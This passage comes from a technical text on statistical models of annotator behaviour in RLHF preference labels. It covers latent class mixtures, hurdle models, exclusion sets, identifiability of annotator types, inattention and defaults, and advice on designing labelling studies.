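5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

Steps 3 and 4 together maximise

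$$\sum_i \sum_m w_{im}\Big(\log \pi_m + \sum_t \log P_m(y_{it})\Big)$$

with the posteriors held fixed. The shares appear only in the first term and the rewards only in the second, so the two steps are separate problems, and the weighted refit is ordinary Bradley-Terry training with a weight on each label. No round can lower the likelihood $\sum_i \log L_i$.

Suppose that every annotator in a very large pool compares B with C five times, and that the analyst knows neither the share of avoiders nor C's lead among ordinary annotators. The analyst starts with guesses of 50% and 0. Anyone who chose C at least once is ordinary. Under these guesses, someone who rejected C all five times is an avoider with probability $0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5^5) = 0.97$. Annotators who always rejected C make up 30.1% of the pool, so the new estimate of the avoiders' share is 29.2%. When each annotator's labels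 are weighted by the probability that the annotator is ordinary, C wins 72.3% of the weighted total, which gives it a lead of 0.96. A second round gives 29.98% and 0.999, close to the true values of 30% and 1. The standard Bradley-Terry fit to the same labels gives C a lead of 0.05.

EM converges more slowly when the classes are hard to distinguish. If ordinary annotators prefer B by 1, the same starting guesses give estimated shares of 43%, 38%, 35%, 34% and 32% over the first five rounds. An analyst who stopped after two rounds would overestimate the share of avoiders by a quarter.

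### Why a Bradley-Terry class can't follow a rule exactly

The example worked because the rule "never C" was built into one class. An analyst who didn't suspect the rule might instead give each class its own Bradley-Terry rewards. If one class came to represent the annotators who never choose C, its estimated reward for C would fall without limit, because a logistic probability never reaches 0 or 1. The same happens with any option that nobody chooses.

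The likelihood hardly helps to choose a stopping point. If a class contains 1,000 rejections of C and no choices of it, the log-likelihood of those labels is $-6.7$ when C's reward is 5 below its rival's, $-0.045$ when it is 10 below, and $-0.0003$ when it is 15 below. Splitting the pool into classes makes this problem common because it groups together the people who never choose C.

Brown, Dickinson and Paskewitz (2016), in *Partially observable latent class analysis (POLCA)*, treat very large coefficients as evidence of a fixed rule. In their survey on mosquito control, an unrestricted fit produced coefficients of about 237 with standard errors near 1,780, but they already become suspicious at values around 3 or 4. A coefficient of 4 implies that a person picks the option over the status quo 98% of the time. It would take about 50 choices to see one exception, and each respondent made only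 nine.

### Hurdle models

Economists first dealt with one rule, always choosing the status quo. *Serial Nonparticipation in Repeated Discrete Choice Models* (von Haefen, Massey and Adamowicz, 2005) adapted hurdle models, which researchers already used for counts with too many zeros, such as the number of trips people make to a beach. A hurdle model has a separate probability $h$ that a person never engages with the options. Everyone else chooses in the ordinary way.

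Write $L^{\text{ord}}$ for the probability of a person's choices if they are ordinary, and $s$ for the probability that an ordinary person picks the status quo every time by chance. The models differ in how they treat people who never chose anything else:

| | Chose the status quo every time | Chose something else at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Single hurdle | $h$ | $(1-h)\,L^{\text{ord}}/(1-s)$ |
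| Double hurdle | $h + (1-h)\,s$ | $(1-h)\,L^{\text{ord}}$ |

The single hurdle attributes every unbroken run of status quo choices to the separate process. The remaining sample can't contain such runs, so dividing by $1-s$ makes the probabilities of the other sequences add up to one. Because $h$ and the rewards are in separate factors, the single hurdle gives the same reward estimates as deleting everyone with an unbroken run and applying this correction. Brown and colleagues omit the division when they restate the model, which makes the model look equivalent to plain deletion. Plain deletion biases the reward estimates because it removes ordinary people who happened to choose the status quo every time.

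The double hurdle model allows for ordinary annotators who happen to answer "neither" every time. Suppose 20% of annotators follow a rule of always answering "neither", and the rest answer "neither" half the time. If each annotator sees three pairs, one in eight ordinary annotators will also answer "neither" to all of them. Then 30% of the pool answers "neither" every time, and a third of those people are ordinary annotators. The single hurdle model would estimate the share of rule-followers at 30%, while the double hurdle model would estimate it correctly at 20%. With eight pairs each, an ordinary annotator has only a 0.4% chance of answering "neither" every time, so the two estimates are nearly the same.

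Hurdle models need an option such as "neither", so they can't be used with forced-choice labels. They also don't account for avoidance, because an annotator who never picks refusals but chooses carefully among other responses clears the hurdle and is then modelled as an ordinary annotator.

### Unrestricted classes

A more flexible remedy gives each class its own logit coefficients, so the analyst can interpret the classes afterwards instead of specifying the form of the rule in advance. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier application to British choices about genetically modified food. One class very strongly preferred the status quo, whatever the alternatives. Another strongly opposed genetically modified food, and its members looked similar in the raw data because they also rejected most of the alternatives. A hurdle model would have combined the two classes, but a developer studying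 similar labels would want to know whether people were rejecting the task or one feature of the options.

The drawbacks are the divergence described above and some loss of information about individuals. Suppose an annotator rejects C for B four times and chooses it once. Under a strict rule, this person can't be an avoider. If the avoiders' class is instead a Bradley-Terry model with an estimated reward for C that is 4 below B's, the posterior probability that they are an avoider is 0.65. This is because one accidental choice of C by an avoider (1.8%) is more than three times as likely as four rejections of C by an ordinary annotator (0.5%).

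Thiene, Meyerhoff and De Salvo (2012), in *Scale and taste heterogeneity for forest biodiversity*, point out that latent class models can also assign people to a known class. Brown and colleagues explain that the analyst can place everyone who always chooses the status quo in one class and let the model sort everyone else. This avoids the loss of information but, like the single-hurdle model, assumes that no ordinary person chooses the status quo every time.

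### Exclusion sets

Partially observable latent class analysis, or POLCA, combines these approaches. For each class, Brown and colleagues specify an exclusion set, the options that members of the class never choose. If $E_m$ is the exclusion set of class $m$ and $S$ is the set of options on offer, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

$$P_m(a \mid S) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \in E_m, \\[4pt] \dfrac{e^{r_m(a)}}{\sum_{c \in S,\; c \notin E_m} e^{r_m(c)}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

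If the exclusion set is empty, the class is an ordinary logit. If the set contains everything except the status quo, the class always chooses the status quo. A set that contains only the status quo describes people who always accept some change but choose among the changes on their merits. The set can vary from task to task, so a class can also exclude whichever program in each task improves health least.

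Class membership is only partially observable. A person who ever chooses an option that a class excludes cannot belong to that class, so POLCA sets their posterior probability of membership to zero. If they never choose the option, POLCA uses Bayes' rule, because an ordinary person may also have passed it over every time. With only an ordinary class and an always-reject class, the likelihood reduces to the double hurdle formula.

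Brown and colleagues recommend fitting unrestricted classes first, looking for very large coefficients or a failure to converge, and then using those coefficients to define exclusion sets. In their survey, the resulting model had 23 parameters and gave almost the same fit as three unrestricted classes with 32. But this procedure chooses and tests the exclusion sets on the same data, so the fit will look better than it would on new respondents.

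Both responses in a chatbot comparison can be in the exclusion set, as when both are refusals. The formula then gives each a probability of zero, although the annotator has to pick one. A program that counted this as choosing an excluded option would classify any avoider who labelled such a pair as ordinary. The simplest solution is to apply the exclusion set only when at least one response is outside it, and to assume that avoiders choose between two excluded responses in the ordinary way or at random.

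The other problem is mistakes. Suppose avoiders accidentally click on the excluded response 2% of the time. The chance of at least one slip is 17% in nine choices and 87% in 100 comparisons. After 100 comparisons, a strict exclusion set would classify most avoiders as ordinary and count their 98 or so deliberate rejections in full when estimating the ordinary reward. It is safer to give avoiders a small fixed probability of choosing the excluded response instead of zero. If that probability is 2%, the annotator who rejected C four times and chose it once is an avoider with probability 0.67 instead of zero, and one with 98 rejections and two slips is almost certainly an avoider. Because the analyst fixes the probability in advance, no coefficient can diverge to infinity.

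### Rule classes in a neural reward model

Giving every class its own reward network would take a lot of compute, and each network would learn from only part of the data. A developer can instead train a single shared reward $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights, and add a few classes that follow fixed rules, such as "always left", "always the longer response" and "never a refusal". These rule classes have no parameters of their own, so the developer only has to estimate the network's weights and the class shares.

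Each label then enters the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a weight:

$$\sum_i \sum_t v_{it} \, \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(\text{winner}_{it}) - r_\theta(\text{loser}_{it})\big).$$

The weight $v_{it}$ is the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to a class whose members would have judged pair $t$ on its merits. For an annotator who is probably a left-clicker, it is close to zero on every pair. For one who probably avoids refusals but otherwise shares the ordinary reward, it is close to zero when exactly one response is a refusal and close to one when neither is. An annotator who chose B over C all five times would have a weight of about 0.003 on those labels but still contribute fully to the comparison of A with B. Deleting the annotator from the dataset would lose that information.

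A developer doesn't have to retrain a large network to completion in every round of EM, which would take too long. If the weights in this loss are up to date, its gradient equals that of the full latent class log-likelihood, so the developer can keep training and recalculate the weights from time to time. The initial reward model can be poor. In the example, the standard fit to all three pairs ranks B above C, but if the developer uses it with the correct 30% share of avoiders, an annotator who rejects C five times still has a 0.91 probability of being an avoider. Giving those labels less weight raises the reward for C, which makes the avoiders easier to recognise in the next round.

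A flexible network can also undermine the method by memorising labels. If it has trained on an avoider's labels and predicts them almost perfectly, the ordinary class will seem to explain them as well as the rule does, and the weight will stay high. To prevent this, a developer can split each annotator's labels into parts and calculate the weights for each part using a network trained on the others. The dataset must also record who gave each label, so none of these calculations are possible with a file that keeps only the majority answer for each pair.

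The statistical argument shows only that such mixtures can recover the ordinary reward if the list of rules is correct. Experiments are needed to find out whether they improve language models in practice.

### How many classes, and which solution

Adding a class can always be made to fit the data at least as well, so analysts penalise extra parameters. The two most common measures are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria,

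$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\log L, \qquad \text{BIC} = k \log N - 2 \log L,$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the sample size. Lower values are better. BIC penalises parameters more heavily in all but the smallest samples and usually selects fewer classes. In the mosquito survey, AIC favoured four unrestricted classes and BIC three, and Brown and colleagues chose three for simplicity.

Even the value of $N$ in the BIC is debatable when people make repeated choices, because it can count people or choices. The BIC values in Brown and colleagues correspond to their 257 respondents, whereas those in von Haefen and colleagues correspond to 3,432 choices by 429 people. With 1,000 annotators who each give 200 labels, the penalty per parameter would be 6.9 if $N$ is the number of annotators and 12.2 if it is the number of labels. People are the better unit for class shares, since more labels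 from the same annotator do not add people to the sample.

A rule class adds only one parameter, its share of annotators, so it passes the BIC test easily. In the example with five comparisons of B and C, the avoiders' class raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.82 per annotator, and a pool of ten people would usually be enough for it to pass. The standard likelihood ratio test can't serve as a stricter check because it assumes that the simpler model lies in the interior of the range of possible parameters, and a share of zero or a coefficient of minus infinity lies at the edge.

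Passing the test shows that annotators differ, but not that they follow the proposed rule. Hess and colleagues found this with 1,676 Danish drivers who each made eight choices between a faster journey and a cheaper one. When everyone in the ordinary class had the same tastes, adding one class that always chose the cheaper journey and another that always chose the faster one improved the log-likelihood by 896, and the two classes made up 19% of the sample. When tastes could vary within the ordinary class, adding the same two classes improved the log-likelihood by only 10, and their combined share fell to just under 10%. About half of the apparent rule-followers may instead have cared a lot about time or money.

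A reward model with one ordinary reward resembles the first of those fits. Annotators with unusually strong preferences will tend to end up in a rule class because no other class fits them. It would be sensible to add at least one more class with its own reward before interpreting the size of a rule class. The new class could share all of the network except the final layer, which would limit the added computation.

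EM can also converge to a poor solution, because it only improves the fit from its starting point. If two Bradley-Terry classes start with identical rewards, both explain every annotator's choices equally well, so the refit gives them the same pooled reward and they never separate. A class that starts with a share of zero keeps it, because every annotator's posterior probability of belonging to it is zero. Other starting points can lead to a local optimum, where any small change makes the fit worse but a very different set of classes would fit better.

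The usual remedy is to run the estimation from several random starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood. Hess and colleagues did this for all their models and found the solutions fairly stable. Repeating it with a full language model would take a lot of compute, but a developer could train only the final layer on fixed features for the trial runs. Rule classes also help, because a class that never chooses a refusal differs from the ordinary class from the first round of estimation.

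### Whose reward the chatbot learns

After estimation, the developer has to combine several classes into one reward for training the chatbot. If the developer uses only the ordinary class, which is a natural choice, everyone else's view of the avoided responses gets zero weight. That may be right for annotators who clicked left to finish quickly, but for those who sincerely object to a kind of response, the developer is deciding that their preference should not count. Excluding annotators through a small weight in the loss function is also harder to notice than deleting their names from the dataset.

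In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study how to combine rewards when annotators belong to different types. Each type's labels determine its rewards only up to an added constant, so a sensible way of combining them should not depend on those constants. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards, plus a constant, satisfies this. They favour weighting each type by its share of people, since any other choice counts people unequally and needs a strong justification.

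The result rules out some attractive alternatives, such as choosing the response that is best for the least satisfied type. Suppose type 1 gives A and B rewards of 0 and 3, and type 2 gives them 2 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so this rule chooses B. Adding 5 to both of type 1's rewards changes none of its labels, but the lowest rewards are now 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule chooses A. B's average reward is 1 higher than A's in both cases.

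However, exclusion sets can leave the average reward without a finite value. If avoiders would never choose C, whatever the alternative, their reward for it is minus infinity, and so is the average, even if they are only 1% of annotators. Brown and colleagues met the same problem with people who never chose the status quo. They estimated values only relative to an option that no class excluded, and argued that the method had correctly exposed a limit of the data. Hess and colleagues reported a median value of travel time across all their classes because the average did not exist. A median reward would not help a chatbot developer, because it depends on the arbitrary constants that the theorem is meant to neutralise.

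The developer must therefore supply a finite value or accept a veto. In the example, suppose avoiders share the ordinary rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B and give C an unknown reward $u$. The average reward for C is $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3u$, which exceeds B's reward of 1 only if $u$ is above $-1.33$. C should therefore rank first if avoiders dislike it moderately and second if they dislike it strongly. Their labels are weak evidence of which is true, because an annotator with $u = -1.33$ would still choose B over C five times out of five with probability 0.63.

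von Haefen and colleagues faced this choice when they valued a conservation plan in a survey where some people had always taken the status quo. If those people had found the questions too confusing, it made sense to assume that they valued the plan as much as everyone else. If they opposed any government intervention, a value of zero or less was more appropriate. The choices couldn't distinguish the two explanations, so the study reported estimates under both assumptions. A reward model developer could do likewise by training one version on the ordinary reward and another with a stated penalty for what avoiders reject, and then checking how much the chatbot's behaviour changes.

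None of these options is available if the labels are anonymous, but Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each label with just one other from the same person allows an approximate correction. They also study methods that train the chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Even when every type labels every pair, these methods reach the right answer with unlimited data only if they discard every pair on which the types disagree. If some annotators are avoiders, that means discarding every comparison in which ordinary annotators chose C over something else. Shirali and colleagues conclude that using the data efficiently requires separate reward models for different people, despite the extra training and storage.

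## What pairwise labels can reveal about annotator types

A latent class fit always returns classes and their shares, even if quite different classes would explain the labels just as well. This is a problem of identification, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the quantity we want. Whether annotator types are identified depends mainly on whether the labels are linked, meaning that the dataset records which ones came from the same person.

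### One label from each annotator

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a negative result for unlinked labels. They describe each response by a list of numerical features $\psi(x,y)$, such as length or politeness, and assume that an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them, $\beta^\top \psi(x,y)$. The weights $\beta$ vary across annotators according to an unknown distribution $f$. There are unlimited annotators, but each one labels a single pair. The data then show only the pooled probabilities

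$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \int \sigma(\beta^\top z)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta, \qquad z = \psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2),$$

and the aim is to recover $f$.

The proof is a counterexample. Suppose half of the annotators have weights $\beta$ and the other half have $-\beta$. The two halves have opposite preferences of equal strength, so every pair splits 50–50. This happens for any $\beta$, including zero, so we can't tell from the labels whether the annotators are strongly divided or indifferent.

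The same problem arises when the groups of annotators differ in size. Suppose length is the only feature, with values of 1 for long responses, 0 for medium ones and −1 for short ones. In one population, 60% of annotators give length a weight of 2 and 40% give it a weight of −2. In another, 20% give it a weight of 2 and 80% always click the left response without reading, while the software randomizes which response appears on the left. Both populations choose long over medium responses 57.6% of the time, and their pooled probabilities also match on every other pair. Unless the dataset records screen positions, a fitted latent class model could show either a large minority who dislike long responses or no such minority.

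### What a third response adds

The two populations choose differently when annotators pick the best of three responses. If each annotator sees a long, a medium and a short response, the medium one wins 12% of the time in the divided population and 29% of the time in the population with left-clickers, because people with strong views about length rarely choose the medium one.

Chidambaram and colleagues generalise this using a 2012 theorem by the econometricians Fox, Kim, Ryan and Bajari. One choice from each of unlimited annotators determines $f$ if:

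- every choice is among at least three responses;
- the responses' features take all values in some region around zero;
- annotators' weights are independent of the features of the responses they see;
- the moments of $f$, which are averages of powers of the weights, are finite and grow slowly enough to determine $f$ (the Carleman condition).

Annotators only have to name the best response, not rank all three.

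A calculation with one feature shows why the third response matters. For a pair whose features differ by $z$, expanding the logistic function around zero gives

$$E[\sigma(\beta z)] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 E[\beta]\,z - \tfrac1{48}E[\beta^3]\,z^3 + \cdots$$

Only odd powers appear. Pairwise labels therefore reveal the averages of $\beta$ and $\beta^3$ but never the average of $\beta^2$, which we would need to measure how divided people are. Now let one response have feature $z$ and two others have feature zero. The first response's share of choices is

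$$E\!\left[\frac{e^{\beta z}}{e^{\beta z}+2}\right] = \tfrac13 + \tfrac29 E[\beta]\,z + \tfrac1{27}E[\beta^2]\,z^2 + \cdots,$$

and no later power of $z$ drops out either. Varying $z$ reveals every moment, and the Carleman condition ensures that only one distribution has those moments. With several features, the same argument applies in every direction.

Annotators who follow exact rules break these conditions. Someone who never picks a refusal has a weight of minus infinity on refusals, so the moments are not finite. Whether a response is a refusal is a binary feature, so it can't take all values around zero. Independence can also fail when people write their own prompts, because people with different tastes may ask for different things. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that choices among three responses would reveal the share of avoiders.

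### Two labels from the same person

The counterexample works only if each annotator gives one label. Chidambaram and colleagues state this condition in the result itself, but elsewhere they extend the conclusion to any finite number of labels per annotator. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), repeats the result without the condition.

Two labels from the same annotator are enough to distinguish the populations above. If every annotator compares a long response with a medium one twice, using different responses each time, both labels favour the same length 79% of the time in the divided population and 56% in the other. The expansion shows that this holds generally. The probability that an annotator chooses the first response in both of two pairs, with feature differences $z_1$ and $z_2$, is the average of $\sigma(\beta z_1)\sigma(\beta z_2)$. This average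 contains the term $E[\beta^2] z_1 z_2/16$, and higher terms contain the other even moments. Therefore, if an annotator's errors are independent from one label to the next, two binary labels per annotator determine $f$ under the same conditions on weights and features as one choice from three.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied labels from one annotator determine that person's weights. They consider this impractical because the number of labels must grow with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model. Learning about a few shared types takes far fewer labels than learning a separate reward for each person. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) computes each item's wins minus its losses for each user, then groups users by these differences. With $r$ types, $m$ items and $n$ users, its algorithm accurately estimates most users'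 scores from on the order of $r\max\{m,n\}\log m \log^2 n$ comparisons per type. If the types are equally common and users outnumber items, each user has to supply on the order of $r^2 \log m \log^2 n$ comparisons, which grows slowly as items are added.

If there are only two types, even unlinked labels usually suffice in principle to recover them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pairwise probabilities for five or more items determine both types' Bradley-Terry scores and their shares, except for a set of parameter values with zero volume. The number five is plausible because five items form ten pairs, enough for the nine unknowns (four free scores per type and one share). Four items form only six pairs, too few for the seven unknowns. The mirror-image types in the counterexample belong to the exceptional set.

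This guarantee is weak for reward modelling because it requires the probabilities for all pairs among five responses to a prompt, and many datasets compare only two. Types close to the exceptional set would also take an enormous number of labels to separate. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) still describes mixtures of Bradley-Terry models as notoriously difficult to analyse.

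### Correlated tastes

Someone who likes one terse answer will probably like another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, represent this with a correlated probit model, in which a random person's utilities for $n$ responses follow a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The pairwise probabilities are then

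$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{s_{ij}}\right), \qquad s_{ij}^2 = \Sigma_{ii}+\Sigma_{jj}-2\Sigma_{ij},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

They prove that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities, even after fixing the arbitrary zero and unit of utility. This is because each probability depends only on the ratio of a gap in means to $s_{ij}$, so after a small change in the means we can adjust every $s_{ij}$ to restore the ratios. If two means are equal, their $s_{ij}$ can change without affecting that pair's probability.

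For example, two terse answers, A and B, and a long answer, C, might have the same average utility across annotators. Every pair then splits 50–50, however the utilities are correlated. If the three utilities are independent and equally variable, each answer wins a third of three-way choices. But if each annotator likes A and B almost equally, C wins about half of the three-way choices, and A and B split the rest.

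Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices determine the means and covariances of the utilities. From these choices one can calculate the probability of any ordering of three items, because the chance that a person ranks $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ third is the chance that $j$ beats $k$ minus the chance that $j$ beats both $i$ and $k$. The ordering probabilities determine the distribution of utilities within each set of three, and overlapping sets put all the utilities on a common scale.

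As before, linked pairs can replace sets of three. If the same person prefers $i$ to $j$ and $j$ to $k$, the two labels reveal the ordering of all three, provided their utilities don't change between labels. The negative theorem applies to data in which every comparison uses a new draw of utilities.

The proven sample sizes are less encouraging when annotators follow rules. The number of three-way rankings that guarantees an accurate estimate grows as $\gamma^{-24}$, where $\gamma$ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. Halving $\gamma$ multiplies this number by almost 17 million. Far fewer rankings may be enough, but the guarantee is useless in practice for a response that almost nobody chooses.

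In simulations with equal means and strong correlations, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a probit model to predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. The model was right 79% of the time after training on best-of-three choices and 50% after training on pairs. Gains were much smaller on real preferences for jokes, films and sushi. In 14 of 16 settings, the best-of-three model and an ordinary logit had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

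### Defaults and inattention

People also differ in how closely they look. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators who fall back on a default, such as a familiar format or the left side of the screen, when a difference is hard to see. The log odds of choosing response $i$ over response $j$ are

$$\ell_{ij} = b_{ij} + a_{ij}(r_i-r_j), \qquad a_{ij}\ge 0,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward that careful consideration would give, $a_{ij}$ is attention and $b_{ij}$ is the default. The formula draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it, although Xing does not derive it fully from that theory.

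With zero attention, only the default affects the labels. If the default is also zero, the labels split 50–50 even when one response is much better, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them gives the two responses equal rewards. Low attention also makes each label less informative. When the gap between two responses is known to be 1 and there is no default, Xing's lower bound on the number of labels needed to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error is four at an attention of 1 and over 300 at an attention of 0.1.

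A single score for each response can reproduce the log odds only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of compared responses, because score differences cancel around a cycle. Xing proves that this condition is also sufficient. We can set one response's score to zero and find every other score by adding log odds along a path of comparisons. If the log odds around every cycle sum to zero, every path to a response gives the same score.

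Cycle sums of zero don't show that annotators are ordinary. The sums are zero if annotators pay equal attention to all pairs and have no defaults, and the scores are then the true rewards in a different unit. But the sums can also be zero if annotators have defaults, such as leaning towards concise answers by a constant amount. The default for each pair is then a difference between two scores, and the fitted reward combines this lean with quality.

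Xing tested the condition on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Fitting a single score to each model left 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares of the log odds unexplained. In simulations with sampling noise alone, this share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half wins. Xing acknowledges that inattention is only one possible cause, because the votes pool many prompts and people with different tastes.

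The more serious result for annotator types is that reward, attention and defaults can offset each other. Pick any rewards $v_i$ and any attention levels, then set each default to

$$b_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - a_{ij}(v_i-v_j).$$

Substituting this into the model reproduces the observed log odds for any choice of rewards. The table applies this to the example in which A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and 30% of annotators never choose C. Neither alternative explanation includes any avoiders.

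| Pair | Pooled log odds | Attention, if rewards are 0, 1, 2 and there are no defaults | Defaults, if C's reward is −5 and attention is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| C over B | 0.047 | 0.047 | 6.047 |
| C over A | 0.475 | 0.237 | 5.475 |

In one explanation, C is the best response but people pay little attention when it is offered. In the other, C is terrible but people choose it by default. More labels of the same kind could not distinguish the two. If we assumed that people never choose by default, the majority would favour the better response in every pair that gets some attention. We still would not know how much better it is without a further assumption about attention, such as that it is equal for all pairs.

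### Do these results rule out exclusion sets?

An exclusion set is a much stronger assumption than "annotators have different weights", and it can make even unlinked pairwise labels sufficient. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of annotators never choose C but share everyone else's view of A and B. Let $b$ and $c$ be the leads of B and C over A. Then

$$P(B\succ A)=\sigma(b),\quad P(C\succ B)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(c-b),\quad P(C\succ A)=(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(c).$$

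The comparison of A and B gives $b$. Dividing C's share against A by its share against B removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves

$$\frac{\sigma(c)}{\sigma(c-b)}=\frac{1+e^{b-c}}{1+e^{-c}},$$

which falls steadily as $c$ rises if $b$ is positive, so only one value of $c$ fits. In the example, the ratio is 0.617/0.512 = 1.205, which gives $c=2$ and then $\varepsilon=30\%$. If sampling error moved C's share against A by one percentage point, the estimated share of avoiders would be 28% or 32%.

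The calculation requires that we know the rule and that A and B have different rewards. If their rewards were equal, the ratio would be 1 for every $c$, and we couldn't use the labels to distinguish a large share of avoiders from a low reward for C. The fit can't confirm the rule either, because three unknowns can match three probabilities exactly, and the inattention explanation also matches them exactly.

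We can use linked labels to distinguish avoidance from inattention that affects everyone equally, because only avoidance makes unbroken runs of B over C so common. But linking doesn't remove the trade-off between reward and default, which applies to each annotator separately. Even if we knew exactly how often a person would choose each response in every pair, we could still attribute their rejections of C to either a low reward or a default. Choices from sets of three don't solve this either, because we can match any choice shares by adding a default for each response in a set. We can therefore use a latent class model to show that 30% of annotators avoid C, but not that they dislike it.

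Comparing a refusal with something worse than an ordinary answer can sometimes distinguish a strict rule against refusals from a strong but finite preference. An annotator whose reward for refusals is 5 below that for ordinary answers will choose a refusal over an ordinary answer less than 1% of the time. If the alternative is instead gibberish, with a reward 8 below that for ordinary answers, this annotator will choose the refusal 95% of the time, whereas one with a strict rule will choose the gibberish. This test can't distinguish a rule from a sincere belief that refusals are worse than gibberish.

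### What a designer can change

The easiest improvement is to store a pseudonymous identifier with every label. Each annotator should label at least two randomly assigned pairs. A few labels per person can reveal how common each type is, but identifying a particular person's type usually takes more.

The dataset should also record which side of the screen each response appeared on. If some annotators always click left and the rest ignore position, a response's win rate is higher on the left than on the right by exactly the share of annotators who always click left. If some annotators always click right, the difference gives only the share who always click left minus the share who always click right.

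Showing annotators the same pair again with the sides swapped can reveal weaker position effects. Suppose a position default $p$ adds to the log odds of choosing whichever response is on the left. The log odds of choosing response $i$ are then $p+a_{ij}(r_i-r_j)$ when it is on the left and $-p+a_{ij}(r_i-r_j)$ when it is on the right. Their average is $a_{ij}(r_i-r_j)$, and half their difference is $p$. If an annotator, or a class of similar annotators, chooses $i$ 90% of the time on the left and 60% on the right, the position default is 0.90 and the log odds without it are 1.30. Defaults about content move with the response, so the swap doesn't remove them.

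Repeating a pair with the options in the same positions shows whether a 50–50 split comes from disagreement or indecision. If each annotator gives the same answer every time, the annotators disagree with each other. If each annotator's answer changes half the time, they are indifferent or not paying attention. Designers need to space out the repeats and vary the sides across annotators, because people may remember their previous answer or click by position.

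To separate attention from reward, a designer could have annotators label some pairs twice, once normally and once with more time or help checking facts. If the extra time or help raises attention without changing the default, the log odds move towards the better response. Response times may also help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference. But judging chatbot answers is a different task, and an annotator who quickly rejects a refusal could either have a clear view or be using a shortcut.

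Annotators take longer to read sets of three responses, but their choices from these sets can be used to test an exclusion set, whereas pairwise labels can only be used to fit one. In the example, the model with 30% avoiders predicts that C will win 46.6% of choices among A, B and C, while the standard Bradley-Terry fit to the three pairs predicts 37.7%.

A "neither" option lets annotators compare every response with the same alternative, so the labels show which responses people find acceptable as well as which they prefer. Annotators who avoid refusals also don't have to choose one when both responses are refusals. But some annotators can come to choose "neither" by default. Designers could occasionally include a pair with one plainly excellent response to distinguish annotators with high standards, who should choose it, from those who reject everything.

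## Other choice models that allow for annotator behaviour

Latent class models sort annotators into groups. Other models instead change the formula for a label's probability by adding a parameter for each annotator, a distribution of tastes or a third option. These models are often simpler to fit, but each can represent only some fixed rules. In the running example, responses A, B and C still have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and 30% of annotators never choose C.

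### Annotator temperature

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, multiply every reward gap by a number $\theta_a$ that belongs to annotator $a$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, a) = \sigma\big(\theta_a\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad 0 \le \theta_a \le 1.$$

The parameter $\theta_a$ is an inverse temperature. An annotator with $\theta_a = 1$ follows the standard choice model, and one with $\theta_a = 0$ guesses. A label's influence on the learned rewards grows with $\theta_a$, so labels from an annotator who guesses have no effect. The same applies to an annotator who always clicks left, because placing the responses at random makes their labels look like guesses.

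The temperature cannot represent a consistent bias, because it scales all of a person's reward gaps by the same factor. An avoider chooses B over A 73.1% of the time, which fits a $\theta_a$ of 1, but never chooses C, although C is the best response. If this person compares all three pairs equally often and we hold the rewards at their true values, the best-fitting $\theta_a$ is 0. The model then discards the avoider's sound comparisons of A and B along with the rule of never choosing C.

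An annotator who never chooses A, the worst response, causes the opposite problem, because their labels agree with the true rewards more often than an ordinary annotator's. Without the upper limit of 1, their best-fitting $\theta_a$ would be about 2, which would represent their rule as unusually good judgement.

### Careful or guessing

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that an annotator considers each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful annotator prefers the first response with probability $p$, then

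$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

Random guessing is hard to distinguish from a temperature on close comparisons. At a reward gap of 1, the better response gets 68.5% of labels with $\eta = 0.8$ and 69.0% with $\theta_a = 0.8$. At a gap of 4, the figures are 88.6% and 96.1%. The first is lower because an annotator who guesses a fifth of the time gets at least a tenth of even the easiest comparisons wrong.

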